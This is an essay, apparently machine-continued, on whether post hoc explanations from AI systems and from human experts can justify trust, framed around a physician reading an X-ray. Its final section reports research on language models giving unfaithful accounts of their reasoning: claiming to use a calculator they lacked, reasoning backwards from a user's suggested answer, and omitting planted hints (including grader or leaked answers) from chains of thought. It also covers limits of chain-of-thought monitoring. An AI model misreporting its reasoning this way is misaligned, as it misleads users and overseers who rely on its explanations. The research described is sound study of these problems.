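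Hatherley and colleagues accept that a post hoc explanation may not by itself justify the system's output. They suggest combining it with an "institutional explanation" of how the developers designed the system and tried to avoid bias, and with information about the system's reliability and the kinds of cases where it performs poorly. This would give the physician better grounds for her decision, though much of the support would come from the system's testing and little from the coloured patch.

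They also concede that a good justification may be a poor guide to action if it wasn't the real reason. If a manager cites a lack of money when turning down a proposal but is really worried about how it would affect their own role, finding the money won't change the decision.

### What an error bound would have to state

Physicists know when they can rely on the ideal gas law. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, it gives nearly the same pressure as the more accurate van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of the molecules. In a quarter-litre container at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives about 100 bar and the van der Waals equation about 62. A student can look up or calculate where the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate.

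Users of AI explanations rarely have anything similar. Páez quotes a 2019 paper by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, who argue that users of an approximation must know where it is accurate and where it fails, or it may mislead them. The patch on the physician's screen doesn't show how different an image could be before the explanation stopped applying. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the altered copies overall, but a good overall fit can hide large errors on some of them.

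Someone using an approximate explanation needs to know how large its error is for different inputs to know when to stop using it. Suppose the black box is f(x) = x² and the explanation is the line 2x − 1, which approximates it near x = 1. The error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², which is at most 0.01 for x between 0.9 and 1.1. It can reach 1 for x between 0 and 2, and it is 4 at x = −1.

A bound for a real system would have a similar form. If f is the black box and g is the simple model, it might state that

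|f(z) − g(z)| ≤ ε for at least 99% of the inputs z in a set N

The developer would have to state the maximum error, ε, and describe N in terms the user can recognise, such as X-rays from a particular type of scanner with a shadow below a certain size. The error is harder to work out for a neural network than for x², but a developer can estimate it by testing. Suppose 300 inputs drawn at random from N all have errors of at most ε. If 1% or more of the inputs in N had larger errors, the chance of missing them all would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the bound holds for more than 99% of inputs in N.

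The choice of N determines whether the test can detect a wrong explanation. A simple model based on race might match COMPAS closely on real defendants even if COMPAS ignores race, so the developer should include in N copies of real records with only the defendant's race changed. If COMPAS ignores race, its scores will stay the same on these copies while the simple model's scores change. For the physician's system, N should include copies of X-rays with only the shadow's edge smoothed.

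In 2024, Oh proposed a similar idea called "bounded factivity", which holds that an explanation can be true within limits that its users explicitly acknowledge. But Oh admitted to having no measurable criteria for it and left open what bounds would be sufficient. Even a precise bound of the kind above would cover only how well the explanation matches the network, which could still be wrong about the patient.

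### From the model to the world

Oh mainly defended the use of post hoc explanations in science, where researchers hope to learn about the world from a model. The central example is a 2024 study in which Lukas Klein and colleagues trained networks to detect type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Explanations of the best model indicated that it relied on nerve structures and two less-studied types of cell, and not on the insulin-producing cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. The explanations also led the researchers to measure how far fat cells were from the islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones. After allowing for age, sex and body mass, they found that the islets were closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes.

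The explanations suggested what to measure, but the measurements were the evidence about diabetes. This fits the philosopher Emily Sullivan's account of how people can understand a phenomenon through a model. As Oh summarises her view, scientists need evidence that connects the model to the phenomenon, but they don't need to know everything about how the model works inside. Sullivan calls a lack of such connecting evidence "link uncertainty". With little of it, a model can show at most how something might happen. Scientists need more to conclude that it actually happens that way.

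Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation don't together justify a claim about the causes or mechanism of the phenomenon being modeled. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither involves checking whether the model works in the same way as the phenomenon.

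A 2021 study examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks responded partly to the markers that indicate the left or right side of the body. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers helped predict the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps accurately showed what the networks responded to, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung. A reader had to know about X-rays to see that only the cloudy areas could be signs of disease.

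In the second case, testing at new hospitals doesn't help. Suppose that everywhere researchers can collect images, sick patients lie differently from healthy ones when they are X-rayed. A model that detects position will then make the same predictions as one that detects disease, and no test on those images can distinguish them. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two models, but the researchers have none. They would have to create one by altering an existing image, or find a ward that puts everyone in the same position. Either way, they would be relying on knowledge about patients that they didn't get from the model or its explanation.

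The third case is a model that is right about everything and uses no misleading features. Imagine two programs that always predict the tides correctly. One calculates the pull of the moon and sun, and the other adds up repeating patterns from old harbour records. If both programs are explained faithfully, only the first explanation describes why tides happen. Someone who knew only that her program was always right and that its explanation was faithful couldn't tell which program she had. If she concluded that she had learned the cause of the tides, she would be right only by luck.

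Developers can avoid some of these problems by building causal assumptions into the model, for instance by forcing it to use only certain features. Oh and Jin reply that the developers have then supplied that part of the structure themselves rather than discovering it in the model.

The 2026 paper mostly narrows Oh's earlier position. Oh already wanted scientists to test the hypotheses that explanations suggest, but also called post hoc methods legitimate tools for producing scientific knowledge. Oh and Jin argue that an accurate description of a model is not even a serious hypothesis about the world until someone connects it to existing theory, other evidence or a possible test. They don't say how much outside support is enough.

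Their argument applies less directly to the physician. They accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions, and she is asking whether this shadow is cancer, not how lung cancer develops. She also already knows what an irregular edge can mean, which is some of the outside knowledge a scientist would need to look for.

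## How human experts explain their decisions

The physician could also show the X-ray to a radiologist. He glances at it, recommends a biopsy and, when she asks why, mentions the shadow's irregular edge. Like the line of text on her screen, his explanation comes after the decision and covers only part of what produced it. She can't inspect his brain any more than she can read the network's weights, but she would probably accept his explanation anyway. Several philosophers think that if she does, she has no good reason to hold the system to a higher standard. Their argument relies on psychologists' findings about how poorly people know what influenced them, so the strength of those findings matters.

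### Wrong about the influences

In a consumer survey described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

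In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". On average, such pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Those reasons may have been true, but they left out the factor that the experimenters had added.

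People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it made the passage more moving. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

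Nisbett and Wilson concluded from that match that people don't observe what influenced them but judge what would plausibly influence anyone, so their reports are accurate only when the real cause is an obvious one. They also cite an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging as a hint, and within 45 seconds people typically thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. When Maier showed some people a useless hint before the real one, all of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one hadn't.

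The radiologist learned long ago that irregular edges suggest cancer. He would mention the edge if it had persuaded him, but he might also mention it if unease about a tumour he missed last week had persuaded him instead.

These experiments show that people can be wrong about what influenced them, but not how often they are. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they largely chose situations where they expected people to be mistaken, though they add that their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report. A reanalysis of a related experiment also found clear evidence that its participants had some access to their own mental processes.

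*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment has little to do with introspection, because it concerns the causes of the shoppers' decision process and not the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she had compared the stockings for sheerness without knowing that she was more likely to choose the last pair she handled. This is a fair point about introspection, but the physician wants to know what made the difference to the radiologist's recommendation, whether or not he could have observed it.

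### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained that nobody was running a research programme that continued Nisbett and Wilson's work, and offered one based on an effect they call choice blindness. In their first experiment on it, participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants objected in only 13% of these trials, and in most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

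Other researchers have reproduced the effect in various domains, as *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes. The size of the effect varies. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of the swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, the researchers altered people's earlier ratings, and participants detected 107 of 264 alterations (40.5%).

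Detection rates are much higher when researchers also count what people say afterwards. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* objected at once to about 10% of the changes but later reported noticing more than half. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports detection rates of 19% at once and 61% when later reports are included. Many people may therefore notice a change but say nothing at the time.

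Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The 64 participants chose between pictures on a computer, without conjuring tricks, and had five seconds to look at the picture presented as their choice before explaining it. Participants' pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them, and the researchers also found that participants had noticed swaps without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of hidden detection. That seems a little strong, since pupils might respond to a mismatch that the person never consciously notices, and one comparison in the first experiment had data from only 11 people. But the low rates of objection in the early experiments probably did exaggerate how blind people are to their own choices.

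Which account is right hardly matters to someone relying on the explanation. A participant who notices the swap but politely explains the choice anyway still gives a reason that didn't lead to her actual choice. A radiologist who has to defend a report he barely remembers writing may do the same.

### Professionals and their own decisions

Judging stockings or photographs is a trivial task that nobody trains for years to do. Psychologists have also studied professionals, using much the same technique that LIME applies to neural networks. They might give a doctor a hundred imaginary patients who differ in age, blood pressure and so on, and fit a simple formula to her decisions. They then compare the weights in the formula with the weights she says she gives to each fact.

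In the 1990s, Jonathan Evans, Clare Harries and colleagues studied British general practitioners prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs. The doctors tended to claim that they used more information than measurably affected their decisions. Paul Slovic and colleagues found in 1972 that the longer a stockbroker had been in the business, the less accurately he described how he weighted financial data. Magistrates usually describe bail decisions as a careful balancing of many facts about the defendant and the offence. But Mandeep Dhami observed several hundred bail hearings in two London courts and could predict the decisions better with a short checklist than with a formula that weighed up all the facts. The checklist covered whether the prosecution, the police or an earlier court had already sought or imposed restrictions.

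All these studies compare a professional with a fitted model, which can be wrong about a person as well as a network. If prosecutors mostly ask for restrictions in serious cases, a magistrate who considers only the seriousness of the offence will look much like one who copies the prosecutor. A formula that adds up weighted facts will misdescribe a doctor who never prescribes below a certain cholesterol level, whatever the patient's other risks.

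How accurately people describe their own judgement also depends on how researchers ask. Reilly and Doherty found around 1990 that students whose stated weights matched their decisions poorly could often pick out the formula for their own decisions from among many other people's. They seemed to know more about their judgement than they could put into numbers.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that experimenters in the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes of each option and adds them up. Morris and colleagues had about 300 people in each study make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine attributes. They fitted several models to each person's choices and compared the result with what the person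 said about how they chose. Only 40% of people weighed all the attributes and added them up. The rest used shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute.

People's stated weights matched the fitted ones well. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Many people had used only one attribute, so they only had to name it, but without them the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% got this entirely right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, and the average among senior faculty was only 0.32.

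Morris and colleagues tested Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain themselves, which implies that a well-informed outsider should identify the weights behind a choice as well as the person who made it. They showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for guessing the weights accurately. The observers still did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants apparently knew something about their choices that an outsider couldn't work out from their behaviour.

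The conditions in the experiments favored accurate self-knowledge. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose and gave them a list of the attributes. A radiologist has to find the features in the image first, and may never put some of them into words. Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured predicted it, including how much insight participants thought they had. The physician therefore can't use how self-aware colleagues seem to tell which of them explain themselves accurately.

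The two bodies of evidence are compatible because people can often report the factors they deliberately considered but often miss influences they weren't aware of. The radiologist is probably right that he considered the edge, but he can't reliably say whether anything else influenced him.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, used evidence of the more pessimistic kind to argue that critics of opaque AI hold it to an unrealistic standard. Applied to trust, their argument runs as follows:

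1. Human experts' explanations are post hoc and partial.
2. People accept these explanations as grounds for trusting the experts' decisions.
3. Explanations of AI decisions are no worse, or at least needn't be.
4. So people should accept explanations of AI decisions as grounds for trust too.

Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires while ignoring the underlying mechanism. They argue that people affected by automated decisions, like the residents in Zerilli's town council example, mostly need to know the main considerations behind them. A car insurer, for example, might tell a customer that driving at night raised her estimated risk. They support a right to an explanation, and accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI could become much more accurate and less discriminatory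 than people are.

Their argument is about justifying actions, which they distinguish from justifying beliefs. When an official gives reasons for refusing parole, the prisoner can appeal against them, even if they are a rationalisation. The physician, however, needs the reasons to indicate that the shadow is cancer.

The first premise is broadly true, but the explanations it covers vary widely in quality. Many of the explanations in the experiments by Morris and colleagues named the factors that mattered most. If the radiologist's explanations usually do this and a software tool's don't, being post hoc and partial is no reason to treat the two alike. The argument therefore depends mostly on the other two premises.

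### What trust in experts rests on

People accept experts' explanations, but that doesn't show that they should. Zerilli and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the request included "because I have to make copies". The phrase gave them no information, since everybody in the queue had to make copies. It had no effect when the person had a lot of copying to do, so people may be more careful when more is at stake. If people accept human explanations too readily, they could end the double standard by expecting more of human experts instead of less of AI.

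One reason for accepting them too readily may be that people think they already know how human experts decide. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked online workers how well they understood the way a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist makes a decision, or the way an algorithm makes the same one. Half of them first had to explain the process in detail. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

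| Decision | Who decides | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Risk of reoffending | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Job interview | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Job interview | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People rated their understanding lower in every case after trying to explain the process, but the ratings fell most for the human decision-makers. People had felt they understood a radiologist much better than an algorithm, and most of that difference disappeared once they had to explain what a radiologist does.

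Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that others do it the same way. In one experiment, people's ratings of how well they understood their own way of judging a defendant correlated at 0.76 with their ratings for a judge, but only at 0.48 with their ratings for an algorithm. In another, people who first described how they differed from a radiologist overrated their understanding of radiologists much less. An experiment on recruiting found that this illusory understanding made people trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones. The participants weren't experts, so the results may exaggerate the physician's illusion. She has had some of the same training as the radiologist, so her guess about how he reads an X-ray is likely to be better than an online worker's.

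Even so, her trust in him probably never rested mainly on his explanations. Bonezzi and colleagues note that judges, recruiters and physicians often decide without explaining how. The physician would normally act on the radiologist's written report without asking how he reached his conclusions. She relies on him because he passed demanding examinations, has read thousands of X-rays, and has colleagues who would have noticed if his biopsies kept finding nothing. Suppose she learned that he was really an accountant. His remark would still draw her attention to the edge, which she could examine for herself, but she would have no reason to defer to his judgement of it.

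Reputation also gives experts a motive to be careful, since a doctor who makes serious mistakes may lose colleagues' respect or a job. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such incentives only because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine has no such motives. This is a reasonable answer to worries about laziness or dishonesty, but reputation also gives the physician information. She hears which radiologists other doctors consult for their own families, and she may know nothing comparable about a newly installed system.

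Contrary to the second premise, therefore, explanations usually accompany trust in human experts but do not seem to be its main basis. Someone who wants to treat an AI system like a human expert would have to compare the two on training, testing and records as well as explanations.

### Whether AI explanations are no worse

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard with two arguments. Their first example is the 2018 crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle, and the aircraft's software pushed the nose down. In terms of the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That description would do little to help prevent another crash, because the important fact is that the design relied so heavily on one sensor. Engineers can often discover such facts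 about software and change the design, but nobody can do the same with a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore conclude that people should expect more of software than of human experts.

This is a good argument for demanding more from developers, but it doesn't show that the explanation on the physician's screen is worse than the radiologist's. The radiologist can't give her a design-level account of how he works either.

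Their second argument does concern the quality of the explanation. A network might recognise dogs by an arithmetical combination of pixel values that corresponds to no human concept. There would then be no belief to attribute to it, and any explanation in everyday words would describe something other than what the network used. Cammarata found that most neurons in one language model have a single main function, which suggests that such features may be less common than people once feared. But one of the main reasons for using AI on X-rays is that it may detect patterns people can't, and people are least likely to have words for those patterns.

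Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, concedes that AI may be as transparent as people but argues that it is opaque in a different way. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone, and are relatively safe, whereas those in AI systems change quickly and vary with the training data and the goals that developers set. Hill's extreme example is an AI that follows its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would decide to do. A more ordinary worry is that an AI system may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect than people's predictable prejudices.

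For example, a tired radiologist may overlook a shadow on a chest X-ray, and the physician knows to allow for that, but he is very unlikely to diagnose cancer because of a metal marker at the edge of the film. When he cites an irregular edge as his reason for a diagnosis, she can therefore dismiss many alternative explanations that she would have to take seriously if an AI gave the same reason. But because people are similar, radiologists with the same training may also share a blind spot, and then a second opinion will repeat the mistake.

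The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that human explanations differ from AI explanations because people who give a reason commit themselves to acting on it, and usually try to do so. If a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, her colleagues will object if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next week. A reason that was false when someone gave it may therefore become an accurate guide to their later decisions.

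He finds some support in follow-up studies of choice blindness. People who had defended the wrong face tended to pick that face when they chose again. In another experiment, the researchers misled people about their answers to a political question. Many then defended the opposite of their original view, and those who had given reasons for it were especially likely to hold it a week later.

LIME and similar tools don't affect the model they explain in this way. If LIME identifies the wrong factor, its report will stay wrong unless a programmer notices and corrects it. Peters worries that people will trust a tool's reasons too much because they are used to getting reasons from other people, who can be held to them.

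Peters accepts that nobody can change what caused a past decision, so his argument helps the physician only indirectly. If the radiologist has told colleagues for twenty years that irregular edges worry him, the habit of acting on that reason may well have influenced his view of this patient. Peters also suggests that many of an expert's hunches began as explicit rules. A student applies a rule about edges deliberately, and after years of practice a suspicious edge just looks wrong. If so, the radiologist's reason is more likely to be true, even if he can't observe his own thinking.

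It is less clear how consistently people act on the reasons they give. Peters relies partly on the observation that people are rarely accused of inconsistency, but that may be because hardly anybody checks. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a selection panel that prefers one candidate because of a PhD and many publications, and on another occasion prefers someone else because of industrial experience and large grants. Listeners normally take each reason to apply only to the case at hand, although they could ask the panel to reconcile the two. An expert who consistently follows a bad reason also becomes more predictable but no more accurate.

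The choice blindness results are also odd support, because people later acted on reasons they had invented for a choice they never made. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that even invented reasons can be useful. Habits, instincts and social customs often guide people well for reasons those people don't know. When people work out which beliefs and desires would have made sense of their behaviour and adopt them, they turn some of that hidden information into a form they can reason with and pass on. A radiologist might feel uneasy about a shadow, look for a reason, decide it was the shadow's edge, and examine edges more carefully from then on. He could teach this to students and test whether it is reliable.

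This works only if the original feeling was based on something real. Someone who rationalises a prejudice only makes it more articulate. An experienced radiologist's rationalisations may well contain useful information about lungs, while a beginner's may only make a guess sound respectable, even though both explanations could use exactly the same words.

The physician can also ask a colleague whether he would still recommend a biopsy if the edge were smooth. His answer could be wrong, like the students' predictions about the passage from *Rabbit, Run*. But she could also tell him that the same shadow appears on an X-ray from six years ago and ask whether he still thinks it is cancer. He can answer by considering the new evidence, without any insight into his first decision, and she learns whether it changes his recommendation. She can't question a coloured patch and a line of text about the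 old X-ray.

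## Language models' explanations of their own answers

Suppose the system reading the X-ray for the physician is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Before it recommends a biopsy, it writes several paragraphs of reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. She can also ask it afterwards why it recommended a biopsy, and it will write an explanation.

The chain of thought comes before the answer, so it isn't literally post hoc. The same network writes both, using the reasoning as part of its input for the answer. But the reasoning can still be a rationalisation. If the network's internal activity already favoured cancer before it wrote any of this, the reasoning might be like the job criteria that the manager wrote to fit her friend's CV.

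An explanation that the physician requests after the model has answered is always post hoc. It is also more likely to be a rationalisation, because the answer is already in the text and the model only has to continue with something that supports it. It is less clear whether the explanation comes from a separate process from the one that produced the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. The design of the networks doesn't settle whether this is true. Some layers carry forward information from earlier words, including internal activity from the point where the model wrote its answer. A model could in principle use that information in its explanation, but only experiments can show whether it does.

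### Why written reasoning can be necessary and still partial

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why a transformer has to write down its reasoning to solve some problems. Information can move up to higher layers and on to later tokens, but it can return to a lower layer only if the model writes it as text, which becomes part of the model's next input. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any calculation with enough consecutive steps has to pass through it.

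Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a network with 40 layers can do one step per layer. It can do 40 steps before it has to write something, so it must write at least four intermediate results. Those results are causes of the answer. But if it writes only those four, the other 195 intermediate results stay inside the network, and the text is a very partial explanation.

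Shorter problems may need no written reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the internal features that represent Texas and activated features for California instead, the model wrote "Sacramento". The model had identified the state as a step towards naming the capital, but readers couldn't see that step in its text.

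A model may also write steps that it doesn't use. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates this with the question of whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The written reasoning correctly gives 2 × 3 = 6, then incorrectly gives 2 + 3 = 23, and concludes "yes" because 6 is greater than 5. If the last step had used the written sum, the answer would have been "no".

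Researchers can look for unused steps by altering a model's written reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. If the answer stays the same after a change, the model could reach it without the reasoning exactly as written. The original reasoning may still have contributed, though, since the model may have corrected the inserted error.

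Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether its explanations matched how it reached its answers. In one problem it needed the square root of 0.64, and it did calculate this from the square root of 64. In another it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation.

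The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem again and added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The next step in the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. In the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The written steps in the cosine problem follow from one another and lead to the answer, so a reader could not tell from them that the model had started with the user's answer.

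As models improve, they need written reasoning for fewer problems. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models that are better at predicting ordinary text are also better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. A future chain of thought could therefore be as accurate as today's and still leave out more of what produced the answer.

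### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. The network had run two calculations in parallel. One roughly estimated the total, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other found only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

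This explanation is partly right, because the network did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the researchers found nothing that corresponded to carrying a 1. They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating its training data, where people describe carrying, and it learns to add through whatever adjustments to its weights give the right totals. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often explain their own behavior by citing causes that would be plausible for anyone.

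*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that, during training, models learned to make good decisions long before they could accurately report how they made them. The ability to report accurately then appeared quite suddenly. A model's accuracy at diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that it explains its diagnoses accurately.

The schoolbook explanation is still a good argument that 36 + 59 = 95, and anyone can check it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using models' explanations in much this way, as arguments for people to evaluate. A medical model, for example, could give the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong for a sum that readers can do themselves, but it is right for an engineer who wants to correct the model's arithmetic,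 because she would waste time looking for a step that carries the 1 when the model doesn't use one.

Explanations written after the answer are sometimes right about the cause. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and then explained that her symptoms suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features representing pre-eclampsia had been active before it answered, although nobody had mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that it had also represented.

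Another patient was a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, and one reason it gave was that chest pain could point to a life-threatening heart condition. The researchers couldn't tell whether that reason had affected its choice. The two explanations read equally well, and a physician would have no way to know that only one had good evidence behind it. Few explanations get even this much checking. The researchers' method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of the computation.

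### The planted-hint test

Most measurements of how much chains of thought leave out come from a test that doesn't require looking inside the network. The researcher does the following:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

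The share that acknowledges it is the model's faithfulness rate.

Suppose the physician's model first calls the shadow an old scar. Someone then adds to the prompt that a senior radiologist suspects cancer, and the model switches to cancer, citing the irregular edge. The edge was in the image both times, so it can't by itself explain the switch. If the edge still contributed, the explanation is partial rather than false, but it omits the radiologist's suspicion, which changed the answer.

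Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, according to Young. They used cues such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, or a pattern in the positions of the answers to sample questions. The cues regularly changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention the cues. Those models were older than today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought.

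In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete.

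Young ran a similar test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases that Young could assess from the text. Another language model, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had no clear relation to the models' size. They also depended on the hint:

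| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These figures don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young's test used more explicit hints, its judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

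The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on how it is judged. Young also used a second procedure, which counted the hint as acknowledged if certain key phrases appeared and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. For the hint citing a Stanford professor, this procedure gave a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Part of the reason may be that a model's reasoning can mention the professor, then give an apparently independent argument for the professor's answer. A reader would learn that the hint was there but not that it had decided the answer.

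Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of the chains of thought mentioned it and none of the final answers did. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, a physician who sees only the conclusion and a short justification would usually not learn about the hint.

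A model's explanation can be just as misleading when it leaves out a correct hint. In another study that Young describes, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints with 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If a model took the right diagnosis from a colleague's note but cited the shadow's edge as its reason, the physician might think she had two independent opinions when she had only one.

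The test can also make explanations look worse than they are. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that even a missing comma can change the answer. With four options, an answer that changed at random would land on the hinted one about a third of the time. The reasoning would then count as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint had not influenced the answer. Young used settings meant to make the outputs repeatable, which reduces this problem, but small changes to the prompt can still alter the answer.

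The test is also limited to models that switch to the hinted answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such switching is becoming less common, so the test will reveal less about the best models over time. It still revealed a lot about the models Young tested, which on average switched in between 20.2% and 44.6% of trials.

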